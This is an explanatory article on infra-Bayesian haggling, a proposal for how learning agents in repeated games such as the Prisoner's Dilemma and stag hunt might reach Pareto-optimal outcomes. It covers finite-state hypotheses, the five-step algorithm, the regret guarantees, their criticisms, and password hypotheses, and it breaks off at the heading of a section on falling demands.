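# Infra-Bayesian haggling: how learning agents might reach Pareto-optimal outcomes in repeated games

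## The problem: why learning agents may fail to cooperate

Infra-Bayesian haggling is a proposal for how self-interested learning agents might come to cooperate when they play the same game with each other repeatedly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, came up with the idea, and Hanna Gabor wrote it up in *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 20 May 2024. Each agent starts with optimistic hypotheses about the other players and drops a hypothesis when play refutes it, lowering its demands until the agents' strategies are compatible. Gabor argues, mostly informally, that two such agents will typically settle on an outcome that neither can improve on except at the other's expense.

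Game theorists have known for decades that cooperation is possible in repeated games. They have had much more trouble explaining how agents who don't initially know each other's strategies would learn to cooperate.

### Too many equilibria

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs (player 1's first):

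| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for some player and worse for none. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is 1, because defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating may yield 0.

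In the repeated game the same players meet without end and see each other's past actions. Gabor assumes that each player knows its own rewards but not necessarily anyone else's. If a player receives r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its utility is

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that weights later rewards less. The factor (1 − γ) turns the sum into a weighted average, so that a player who gets 2 in every round has utility 2. As γ approaches 1 the players become very patient, and any single round hardly counts.

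Cooperation can be stable if the players are patient enough. If player 2 uses tit-for-tat, it cooperates in the first round and then copies player 1's previous move. Player 1 gets 2 by always cooperating. If player 1 always defects, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 3 − 2γ. If it alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, it averages 3/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 these averages are 1.2 and about 1.58. When γ is at least one half, neither is greater than 2, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

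But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at every γ, since cooperating with a permanent defector only turns a 1 into a 0. Many other equilibria exist too. According to the folk theorem for two-player games, if the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they can reach through some pattern of joint actions are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its maximin value. With more players, the threshold is the payoff to which the others can hold a player down, which may be higher. The idea of the proof is that the players follow the pattern, and if one deviates, the other holds it to its maximin value forever. For example, suppose the players repeat a cycle of three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which only player 2 defects. Their average payoffs are 1.5 and 2.25, and player 1 accepts being exploited every fourth round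 because the alternative is 1.

So we can infer very little from equilibrium about what patient players will do. Kosoy made this point in the forum thread *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, against the common view that tit-for-tat has solved the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. (FDT is functional decision theory, under which a player should cooperate with an opponent who reasons the same way, even in a single round.) Kosoy added that the cooperative equilibrium depends on how the players discount later rounds. If all rounds count equally and the players know which is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Tit-for-tat is then only an approximate equilibrium.

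### Alice, Bob and the grain of truth

Perhaps learning could do the selecting. Suppose Alice is a Bayesian agent. She has a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about how Bob plays. She updates it as she watches him, and she plays whatever is best given her current beliefs. Updating multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave to what happened, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Alice can count on learning to predict Bob only if her prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the way Bob behaves.

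If Bob is as complex as Alice, Alice's hypothesis space usually won't include him. Kosoy gave a computational reason in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent itself. The agent is therefore too complex to fit into its own hypothesis space, and so is an equally complex opponent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, describes the same problem as an infinite loop, which Alice enters if she simulates Bob while he is simulating her.

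Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who respond optimally to their beliefs will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that nothing happens to which a player had given probability zero. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, stresses how demanding that condition is, since even a prior that spreads over every strategy can violate it. For example, suppose that Bob always cooperates, while Alice believes that he cooperates in each round with some fixed probability q and regards all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She gives n cooperations in a row the probability 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. She therefore gave probability zero to Bob cooperating forever, even though q = 1 was among the values she allowed.

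Her forecasts are still good. After 98 rounds, she expects Bob to cooperate next time with probability 0.99. But Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that for a large class of games, it isn't enough to replace the grain of truth with the weaker requirement that forecasts become accurate along the path of play. In these games, no beliefs meet all three of the following conditions: the players can learn to predict the strategies they consider possible; each player has a best response among the strategies its opponent considers possible; and these sets of strategies are diverse enough not to depend on an agreement made beforehand.

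In Nachbar's example, two players are each certain that the other chooses between heads and tails with fixed odds, regardless of history. Each could learn those odds. But the best reply to such an opponent is to watch the frequencies and adapt, which is not a strategy with fixed odds. So each player adapts while wrongly believing that the other does not. The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy, which Nachbar calls an evil twin, such that if Bob played it and Alice learned to predict him, she would discover that she should play differently. Diverse beliefs have to allow for the possibility that Bob plays the evil twin, and once they do, Alice's strategy cannot be optimal.

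The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because one action there is best whatever the opponent does in a round. But the players can still fail to cooperate. If both believe that the other cooperates with a fixed probability regardless of history, each will always defect, since it expects its actions to have no influence on the other. Both then learn that the other always defects. Their predictions are correct, their strategies are optimal, and they have reached a Nash equilibrium in which each gets a payoff of 1.

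Two later results partly overcome this problem. Norman observes that an evil twin often hurts itself too. For example, in a game where both players earn something only if they choose differently, if Alice always plays heads, the twin also plays heads and neither ever earns anything. An opponent who cares about its own payoff would not do this, so Alice doesn't need beliefs that would let her learn the twin's strategy. Norman requires only that optimal play be learnable, and shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with diverse beliefs in many coordination games. The conflict remains in games like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the twin benefits from hurting Alice.

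The other result, in Kang's (2026) *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, drops the assumption that agents respond exactly optimally to their beliefs, which is a poor description of language models. Kang's agents instead draw one hypothesis about the opponent at random from their current beliefs and play a best response to it. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss from acting on a single draw is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, that probability goes to zero, and Kang proves that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

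The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Kang excludes games of the matching-pennies type and gives each agent a finite set of hypotheses about the opponent's strategy. The true strategy must be in the set and have positive probability. Every other hypothesis must keep making detectably different predictions along the path of play, and every strategy in the set must give every action at least some fixed minimum probability. Requiring the set to include the true strategy is the grain of truth assumption again, in its plainest form. The minimum-probability requirement is hard to reconcile with it. Since the true strategy is in the set, the opponent must keep trying every action at that minimum rate, which an agent that is nearly certain and strictly prefers one action would not do. Kang suggests adding small random trembles to the hypotheses, but then the players' actual behaviour must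 tremble too.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein addressed the grain-of-truth problem with agents that can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of machines which may themselves consult it. It answers randomly where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Agents with such an oracle can include one another in their priors. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there are many reflective oracles and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, which means somebody must have coordinated their design in advance. For agents that different people build separately, that requirement assumes away a large part of the problem.

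Even complete success here would deliver only a Nash equilibrium, and the folk theorem implies that a repeated game can have many equilibria, including some that are bad for every player. In Kang's experiments, two copies of a language model played 200 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In rounds 161 to 180, the version that samples a hypothesis and responds to it was on an equilibrium path 87.8% of the time, averaged over 20 matches. Kang points out that this score counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as successes, and then tests for particular cooperative equilibria.

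### Partial models and worst-case planning

Kosoy's approach starts from infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel developed. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the truth may lie outside the agent's model class. The grain-of-truth problem is one such case.

Infra-Bayesianism mainly changes what counts as a hypothesis. A Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest version, a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members). For an event that either occurs or doesn't, this might be the set of all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent plans for the worst case within the set instead of averaging over it. Its uncertainty within the set is Knightian, meaning that it attaches no probabilities to it. If offered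 10 points if the event occurs, the agent values the offer at 3 points and would rather have 4 for certain, even though the offer is worth 4.5 at the top of the range.

Sets of this kind can express partial models. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits, with the hypothesis that every bit in an even position is zero. The hypothesis doesn't constrain the odd bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. A Bayesian can't leave the odd bits unspecified, because any single distribution, including an average of many, assigns probabilities to them. An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over its hypotheses. Kosoy says that if the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it.

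This makes Alice's task much easier, because she no longer needs a hypothesis that fully describes Bob's behavior, only one that his behavior is consistent with. One such hypothesis is "Bob cooperates in every round that follows one in which I cooperated", which leaves his behavior in other rounds unspecified. It holds if Bob plays tit-for-tat, and also if he cooperates after Alice cooperates but runs some complicated program whenever she defects. Under this hypothesis, a patient Alice does best by always cooperating. This guarantees her 2 per round from the second round on, whereas after defecting she must plan for the worst Bob could do.

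### From the maximin value to haggling

The most cautious hypothesis is that Bob may do anything. This is true of every Bob, and planning for the worst case under it gives Alice exactly her maximin value. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore secure that value against any opponent, however complex. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* Kosoy remarks that this more or less settles convergence to Nash equilibria in repeated two-player games, "in a rather disappointing manner". By the folk theorem, every achievable pair of payoffs above the maximin values is an equilibrium pair, so guaranteeing the maximin value already guarantees payoffs in the equilibrium range. But an agent can do this by learning the rules of the game but nothing about the other player, for example by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

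Kosoy wanted more than this. In April 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed guarantees for several interacting agents as desirable, either that they converge to some game-theoretic solution or that each agent gets at least a certain amount. By Kosoy's account in the debate thread, results stronger than the maximin value were hard to find "until very recently". Kosoy reported there a new line of inquiry, tentatively named "infra-Bayesian haggling", in which agents in repeated games seem to converge to outcomes that are nearly Pareto-optimal and above each player's maximin value. Which outcome they reach depends on their priors, and an agent may do better with a harder or softer bargaining stance depending on whom it expects to meet.

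When announcing the result, Kosoy cautioned that it holds in some limit, under assumptions about the learning algorithm that were not yet fully understood, and that the method still looks more like trial and error than like learning how another mind works. Kosoy hoped to write it up within a month or so, but Gabor eventually did so, expanding a draft by Kosoy during a scholarship at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* presents the idea as a research direction for others to take up, and works it out for a toy model in which hypotheses specify which actions the other players might take but not how likely those actions are.

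## The learning algorithm and what is proved about it

In *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Gabor has Alice's hypotheses describe Bob as a machine with finitely many states. This is a compromise between hypotheses of the form "Bob always plays this action", which can't describe someone who reacts to Alice, and arbitrary functions from histories to probabilities over Bob's actions, which are too complex for her to compute with.

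### Hypotheses as finite-state machines

A regular decision process (RDP) consists of finite sets of states, actions and observations, an initial state s₀, an observation kernel B and a transition function T. Alice chooses the actions, and her observations are Bob's actions. When Alice takes action a in state s, B(s, a) gives the probability of each action Bob might take. If Bob takes action o, the process moves to state T(s, a, o).

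An infra-RDP replaces this single distribution with a closed convex set of distributions. Gabor's toy model uses a special case, the sharp infra-RDP, in which B(s, a) is the set of actions available to Bob. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs two states. In the initial state Bob can only cooperate, in the other he can only defect, and Alice's latest action determines which state comes next.

Sharpness makes refutation unambiguous, because a hypothesis is refuted exactly when Bob does something outside B(s, a). It also prevents Alice from expressing frequencies. If Bob defects at random one time in ten, the closest she can come is a machine that cooperates nine times and then defects once, which Bob will soon refute. Only the vacuous hypothesis ⊤, which has one state and allows every observation, is true of him. Every agent's hypothesis set includes ⊤, so no agent ever runs out of hypotheses.

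The last restriction rules out traps. Suppose Bob plays the Grim strategy: he cooperates until Alice first defects, and then defects forever. If Alice begins by testing whether he tolerates defection, she can never again get more than 1 in a round, however good her other hypotheses are. Gabor therefore requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning that Alice can eventually return to the initial state s₀ from any state, though weaker conditions would also suffice. Tit-for-tat is resettable, unlike Grim, because Alice can restore the initial state by cooperating once.

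This keeps Grim out of Alice's hypotheses, but she may still meet a Grim player, and then no resettable hypothesis will help her much. Suppose Bob plays Grim and a resettable hypothesis is true of him whatever Alice does. She could defect once and then return to s₀, and Bob would still defect forever. The hypothesis must therefore allow Bob to defect permanently starting from s₀, so it can't guarantee her a payoff above 1.

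### Five steps

The value of a hypothesis h is the best payoff that Alice can guarantee herself if h is true:

V(h, γ) = max over policies π of (min over behaviours of Bob that h allows of Alice's utility).

The policies are stationary, which means that Alice's action depends only on the current state of the machine. Bob's behaviour may depend on the whole history. Each agent has its own finite set of hypotheses and its own prior over them, and proceeds as follows:

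1. Collect the hypotheses that play has not refuted.
2. Among these, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to the prior.
4. Compute the policy that is optimal if this hypothesis is true.
5. Follow that policy until play refutes the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

The prior matters less here than in Bayesian learning. Gabor imagines that it favours simple hypotheses and that the agent ignores hypotheses above some level of complexity. Among the rest, the prior only breaks ties, so Alice will act on a far-fetched hypothesis worth 2.9 before a very plausible one worth 2.8.

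So Alice is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic when choosing between them. If she were also pessimistic when choosing, she would plan for the worst case across all her hypotheses, including ⊤, and would only play for her maximin value.

The optimism comes from upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms. These solve bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" whose average rewards it doesn't know. UCB scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often, then chooses the arm with the highest score. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains why this works. Either the optimistic estimate is accurate and the agent is in the best case, or the agent learns something that substantially narrows its uncertainty, which cannot happen too often. In haggling, hypotheses take the place of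 arms, so Alice either gets the payoff she expects under the most attractive hypothesis or rules that hypothesis out.

Suppose that Alice has three hypotheses about Bob in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that γ is at least one half. "Bob always cooperates" has value 3, since she can defect every time. Tit-for-tat has value 2, and ⊤ has value 1. If Bob really plays tit-for-tat, the game goes like this:

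| Round | Alice's current hypothesis | Alice | Bob | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always cooperates | defects | cooperates | 3 |
| 1 | Always cooperates | defects | defects | 1 |
| 2 | Tit-for-tat | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| 3 onwards | Tit-for-tat | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |

Her discounted average is about 1.85 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

Round 2 depends on a requirement that the five steps leave implicit: Alice's policy has to be optimal from the state she is actually in. When she adopts the tit-for-tat hypothesis, its machine is in the state where Bob defects next. The policy of cooperating in the initial state and defecting in the other is also worth 2 when measured from the initial state, because it never leaves that state. But if Alice followed it now, she would be stuck in mutual defection.

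If Bob always defects, his first move refutes both optimistic hypotheses. Alice falls back on ⊤ after one round, defects forever and gets 1 per round, which is the most anyone can get against him. If he plays Grim, her rewards are 3, 1, 0, 0, and then 1 forever, although she could have had 2 in every round by never defecting.

### The guarantee for a single learner

Gabor's Proposition 1 generalises the first two cases. Suppose Alice's finite set H contains a hypothesis h that is true of Bob and has positive prior weight. Then, as γ approaches 1, her guaranteed utility is at least the limiting value of h, whatever Bob does within the bounds of h. If several of her hypotheses are true, she gets at least the value of the best one.

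The proof starts from the fact that play never refutes h, so h is always available in step 2. Since Alice picks an available hypothesis with the highest value, every hypothesis she acts on has a value of at least V(h, γ).

Most of those hypotheses may be false, but Alice still gets at least about the value of whichever one she is acting on. While she acts on a false hypothesis g, everything Bob does is compatible with g, and we can track which state of g's machine the play has reached. Whenever the machine returns to an earlier state, the steps in between form a cycle. Suppose that her average reward over some cycle were well below the value of g. A Bob who repeated the same actions forever would also be compatible with g. Alice's stationary policy would repeat as well, and her utility would stay below what g guarantees, which is a contradiction. The argument needs a small correction because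 the cycle may not start at s₀. Since g is resettable, Alice could get back to s₀ within N steps, where N is the largest number of states in any of her hypotheses. If R is the largest difference between two rewards, this detour lowers her utility by at most (1 − γ)NR.

The rest is counting. Gabor divides the time spent on each hypothesis into at most N cycles, with a few single steps between them. The possible losses are:

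- at most |H|(N + 1) rounds that belong to no cycle, end a cycle or refute a hypothesis, each costing at most (1 − γ)R;
- at most |H|N cycles, each costing at most (1 − γ)NR;
- at most (1 − γ)NR under the hypothesis that Alice finally keeps.

When N is at least 2, these add up to at most (1 − γ)·3|H|N²R. For a fixed H, this bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

In the example with three hypotheses, the bound is 108(1 − γ), while Alice's actual loss against tit-for-tat is about 2(1 − γ). The bound gets much worse as H grows. The Prisoner's Dilemma has 20,736 sharp machines with two states, because each of the four state-action pairs has three possible non-empty sets of observations, and each of the eight combinations of state, action and observation has two possible successors. Many of these machines are equivalent or not resettable, but an agent that considered them all would have a bound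 of about 750,000(1 − γ). With three states, there are 387 million machines.

Some dependence of this kind may be unavoidable. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a prediction problem whose hypotheses, like sharp ones, list what is possible without assigning probabilities. The learner predicts a set of labels, and makes a mistake if the set omits the label that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis predicts a single label, the learner can follow the majority of its remaining hypotheses. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of |H|. Hypotheses that allow several labels are harder to refute. Kosoy gives a class of n hypotheses in which the k-th requires the label 1 in situation k and allows anything elsewhere. An observation can refute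 at most one of these, and an adversary can force n − 1 mistakes. For infinite classes, the worst-case number of mistakes over T rounds is bounded, grows roughly like √T, or grows in proportion to T. These results are about prediction, so they don't directly limit what a haggling agent can earn.

Proposition 2 extends the guarantee to an infinite set of hypotheses. There are countably many sharp infra-RDPs, so they can be listed. An agent with discount factor γ considers only the first k, and k increases as γ approaches 1, slowly enough that the loss still vanishes. By the bound above, the agent can admit the k-th hypothesis once 1 − γ is below 1/(3k²N²R), where N is now the largest number of states in any of the first k hypotheses. Then, for every true hypothesis on the list, the agent's utility in the limit is at least that hypothesis's value. Gabor states this for all sharp infra-RDPs,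 but the proof uses Proposition 1, so it covers only the resettable ones.

The agent in Proposition 2 follows a different policy for each γ. Gabor would prefer a single policy that keeps adding hypotheses, but this would make cooperation less stable. Even after settling into a good pattern, each player would sometimes deviate to test a new, more ambitious hypothesis, and doing so might refute the other's hypotheses. Gabor hopes the players would settle again each time.

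### What the guarantee leaves out

If ⊤ is Alice's only true hypothesis, Proposition 1 guarantees her only the value of ⊤. This is her maximin value in pure strategies, since her policy is deterministic and the worst case lets Bob's action depend on hers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, randomising would not raise this guarantee. In matching pennies for a stake of 1, ⊤ is worth −1, but she could guarantee an average of 0 by tossing her coin. Kosoy notes that in the bandit setting, an agent facing a set of distributions can sometimes do better by randomising than by any deterministic choice, so a more general algorithm should be able to recover the difference.

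The proposition also establishes little about what happens when Bob is haggling too. The proof uses the truth of h only to conclude that play never refutes it, so Alice gets at least the value of any hypothesis that survives. But which hypotheses survive depends on what both agents do, and the proof gives no way to predict which ones will.

Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* criticizes infra-Bayesian guarantees more broadly. These guarantees limit an agent's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. If the world is more favorable than that worst case, the agent can still get only the worst-case value and have no regret.

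Suppose an agent loses 1 point whenever it takes action Y, nothing when it takes action X, and 10 points whenever it observes a 1. It plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X at the first deviation. This policy is foolish in a world that produces exactly that sequence whatever the agent does. But if the agent's hypotheses only constrain each round separately, its regret still goes to zero under all of them. This is because an adversary with enough control to maintain the pattern could do more damage by showing 1s all the time, so the worst case never contains the pattern.

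Matolcsi shows that richer hypotheses can remove such failures even when none of them describes the world completely. One example uses a sequence with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square greater than 1, and a 0 elsewhere. The hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0" captures most of this pattern. An adversary bound by the hypothesis could show more 1s than the sequence contains, but that would reduce the agent's payoff by only about 0.6 points per round. If the agent responded to the sequence by playing Y, the adversary could instead make it lose a full point by producing the sequence. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't have that weakness. However, Matolcsi doubts that anyone will find a class of hypotheses that is detailed enough to give good guarantees in general and still small enough for a realistic agent.

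Matolcsi illustrates the problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns it. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses explain, the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid touching the stove again. Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent has to explore in order to learn, and that a prior that is both rich and tractable probably exists, since simple deep-learning algorithms do well across many domains. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that its luck elsewhere shouldn't matter. Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound does not rule out this behaviour, but argued that a natural algorithm such as UCB would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

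This reply defends the algorithm but doesn't answer the criticism of the guarantee. It is partly persuasive for haggling, because Gabor specifies the algorithm. Kosoy looked for a stronger formal requirement but found that a hypothesis can have several optimal policies, some of them silly. Under ⊤, for instance, an agent might respond to a pleasant surprise with an action that needlessly lowers its payoff, because in the worst case the surprise never comes. Gabor's stationary policies exclude that example, since ⊤ has only one state and the agent must always do the same thing in it. With more states, though, an agent can again have several policies that are equally good in the worst case.

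### Adding probabilities

Gabor lists the extension to general infra-RDPs as an open problem. The main obstacle is that refutation becomes statistical. Suppose Alice's hypothesis is that Bob cooperates with probability at least 0.9 after she cooperates. If it is true, ten defections in a row have a probability of at most one in ten billion, but they are still possible. Whatever cut-off she uses, she may discard a true hypothesis by bad luck, so the first step of the proof no longer holds with certainty. A more lenient cut-off makes this less likely, but she then keeps false hypotheses for longer. If Bob actually cooperates 89% of the time, she needs about 8,000 rounds before the difference amounts to three standard deviations.

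Recent work on infra-Bayesian regret provides some of the tools. In Kosoy's bandit setting, each arm has an unknown set of outcome distributions, and an adversary chooses one from the set in every round. A UCB-style algorithm keeps the total regret over T rounds to roughly √T for a broad class of hypotheses with a linear structure. But bandits have no state, so what Bob may do in a round can depend on Alice's action in that round but not on her earlier actions. Alice therefore can't formulate the hypothesis that Bob plays tit-for-tat.

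*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) comes closer, with a workable statistical version of refutation. Its algorithm maintains a running estimate of how the environment responds, adds up how far these estimates have been from what each model allows, and discards a model when the total exceeds a threshold. For a finite class H of models, the threshold can be as low as ln(2|H|/δ) while a true model still survives with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimates come from a kind of prediction market in which every model places bets. A true model would profit reliably whenever the market strayed from it, and since the total wealth is fixed, the market can't keep straying for long.

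The framework covers environments with states, and the regret still grows only like the square root of the number of episodes. However, each episode has a fixed length, after which the environment resets, whereas a repeated game never resets and Alice has to find her own way back to s₀. The algorithm also balances possible regret against the information it would gain, rather than committing to the most attractive surviving hypothesis. Gabor's argument depends on that commitment, and *Infra-Bayesian haggling* names the reliance on a UCB-type algorithm as the main reason the proposal is less natural than it should be.

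Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of roughly √T for a linear case in which both the arms and the outcomes form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved. They also show that small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, including one that replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by the probability distributions over a finite set of actions such as Bob's. With only a few arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits suffice for the simplex. In a repeated game, however, Alice chooses among whole policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

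The first experiments are also limited to problems without states. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent on a two-armed bandit. In "risky" worlds, the arm that usually pays better occasionally loses 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent put the figure at 1%, its median regret was 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, its median regret was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the two kinds of world and planned for the worse one. A haggling agent with one hypothesis for each kind would have started by acting as if the world were safe.

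## Two players: how demands fall and where they settle

Suppose Alice and Bob both run the algorithm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with the three hypotheses from the earlier example: the other player always cooperates, the other player plays tit-for-tat, and ⊤. Both start with "always cooperates", which is worth 3, so both defect. Each sees the other defect in the first round, which refutes both "always cooperates" and tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating. Only ⊤ remains, so both defect forever and get 1 per round, whereas Alice soon learned to cooperate when she played against a real tit-for-tat player.

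Both optimistic hypotheses fail because they restrict the other player from the first round, when each agent is still trying to exploit the other. A more useful hypothesis would allow anything for a while and require cooperation afterwards.

### Passwords

The password hypotheses in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* have this form. A password hypothesis is the belief that after the agent plays a certain sequence of actions, the others will keep to a cooperative pattern as long as the agent does. In the simple version, the pattern is a single joint action, repeated. For example, Alice might believe that the password "defect, cooperate, defect" leads to mutual cooperation:

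```
s₀ --defect--> s₁ --cooperate--> s₂ --defect--> s₃ --cooperate--> s₃ --cooperate--> ...
```

In s₀, s₁ and s₂ Bob may do anything, so he can't refute the hypothesis there. In s₃, if Alice cooperates, Bob must cooperate too. If Alice takes an action that leaves the chain, the machine returns to s₀. A patient agent loses almost nothing while entering the password, so the hypothesis is worth about 2.

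In games with several Pareto-optimal outcomes, the password may lead into a loop of states instead of a single state. Each state has an action for Alice and the action that Bob must take in reply. One such loop consists of three rounds of mutual cooperation and one round in which only Bob defects.

Bob has not agreed to any password and doesn't know that Alice is entering one. Even so, two password hypotheses can keep each other from being refuted. Suppose Alice finishes her password in round 12 and Bob finishes a different one in the same round. Both cooperate in round 13. Each sees what they expected, so neither ever changes their behaviour. Each acts as if their own password had worked, although neither password had any effect.

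### When one outcome is best for everyone

Gabor starts with a generalised stag hunt, meaning any game with a unique Pareto-optimal outcome. For every outcome of a finite game, some Pareto-optimal outcome is at least as good for every player, so if there is only one, it is best for everyone. In the original stag hunt, two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Let a shared stag be worth 2 to each hunter, a rabbit 1, and hunting stag alone 0.

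Gabor conjectures that haggling agents will find the best outcome. Player i's hypotheses are sharp infra-RDPs with at most Nᵢ states. The total prior weight of each player's password hypotheses must stay above some positive number α as Nᵢ grows, and the passwords must vary enough in length. The agents should then reach the best outcome with probability 1 in the limit as the largest Nᵢ goes to infinity. (The supporting argument actually needs every Nᵢ to grow, since an agent with few passwords may run out of them.)

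The argument is a sketch. Suppose all agents have the same limit N, and an agent takes about N rounds to refute a false hypothesis. Since it draws a password hypothesis with probability at least α, it finishes a password about once every τ = N/α rounds. In successive windows of τ rounds, the position at which each agent first finishes a password moves like a random walk. If these positions ever coincide, the agents start playing the best outcome together and never stop. With k agents there are τᵏ combinations of positions, while the number of passwords grows like 2ᴺ, so for large N the positions should coincide long before the agents run out of passwords.

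For example, let N = 30 and α = 0.1, so that τ = 300. If positions are independent and evenly spread, two agents meet in one window out of 300, or after about 90,000 rounds on average. Three agents need about 27 million rounds. With two actions to choose from, each agent has about a billion passwords.

Several steps need more support than Gabor gives them:

- **How long a false hypothesis lasts.** Gabor says that refuting one should usually take more than N rounds, but the next step needs an upper limit. In the stag hunt there is one. No reward exceeds 2, so a hypothesis worth 2 in the long run can't allow Alice to go round a cycle that pays less. It therefore survives at most N − 1 rounds in which she gets less than 2.
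- **The weight on passwords.** The conjecture restricts the initial prior, but agents draw from the hypotheses that have survived. A simplicity prior gives short passwords the most weight, and agents use these up first. The argument needs the passwords' share to stay above α among the survivors.
- **Varied lengths.** If every password had five actions and Bob were two rounds behind Alice, he would usually stay two rounds behind. They could still meet if his last two actions happened to be "stag, stag", because Alice would then see what she expected while he caught up.
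- **Running out.** An agent can also refute passwords that it enters by accident. But in any round it completes at most one password of each length, so at most N − 1 in all. With N = 30, its passwords last for at least 37 million rounds.

For any γ below 1, a password hypothesis is worth slightly less than the pattern it leads to, because the worst may happen while the agent enters the password. If Alice's password is the single action "rabbit", the hypothesis is worth 1 + γ, whereas "Bob always hunts stag" is worth exactly 2. An agent that follows the algorithm literally starts with a hypothesis worth exactly 2, if it has one. Two such agents both hunt stag in the first round and never stop. This makes the stag hunt trivial, but it is a problem for the random-walk argument in harder games, since the agents would work through their passwords roughly from short to long instead of drawing lengths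 at random. Gabor's argument implicitly uses the limiting values, which are equal for all passwords that lead to the same pattern. An agent could get a similar effect by treating nearly equal values as ties.

Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, proved a related result for two-player games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. Each player is fairly sure that the other maximises its payoff, but assigns a small probability to the other being an automaton whose moves depend only on the last few moves it has seen. If the possible automata include all those that repeat a single action forever, the repeated game has pure-strategy equilibria, all with payoffs close to the best pair.

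The idea is that in a bad equilibrium Alice could imitate an automaton that always hunts stag. Bob would experiment to learn which automaton he was facing, and would end up hunting stag too. He can risk this because an automaton with a short memory can't keep punishing him for an old move. If a Grim-like automaton is likely enough, Bob may not take the risk, and bad equilibria survive. Gabor's requirement that hypotheses be resettable serves much the same purpose.

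Aumann and Sorin assume that the players are already in equilibrium, which haggling does not. Their result also fails for mixed strategies, where each player's uncertainty about the other leads to mistrust. Haggling agents choose their hypotheses at random too, but they assign no probabilities to each other's actions, and the randomness lets their demands meet.

### Falling demands in the Prisoner's Dilemma

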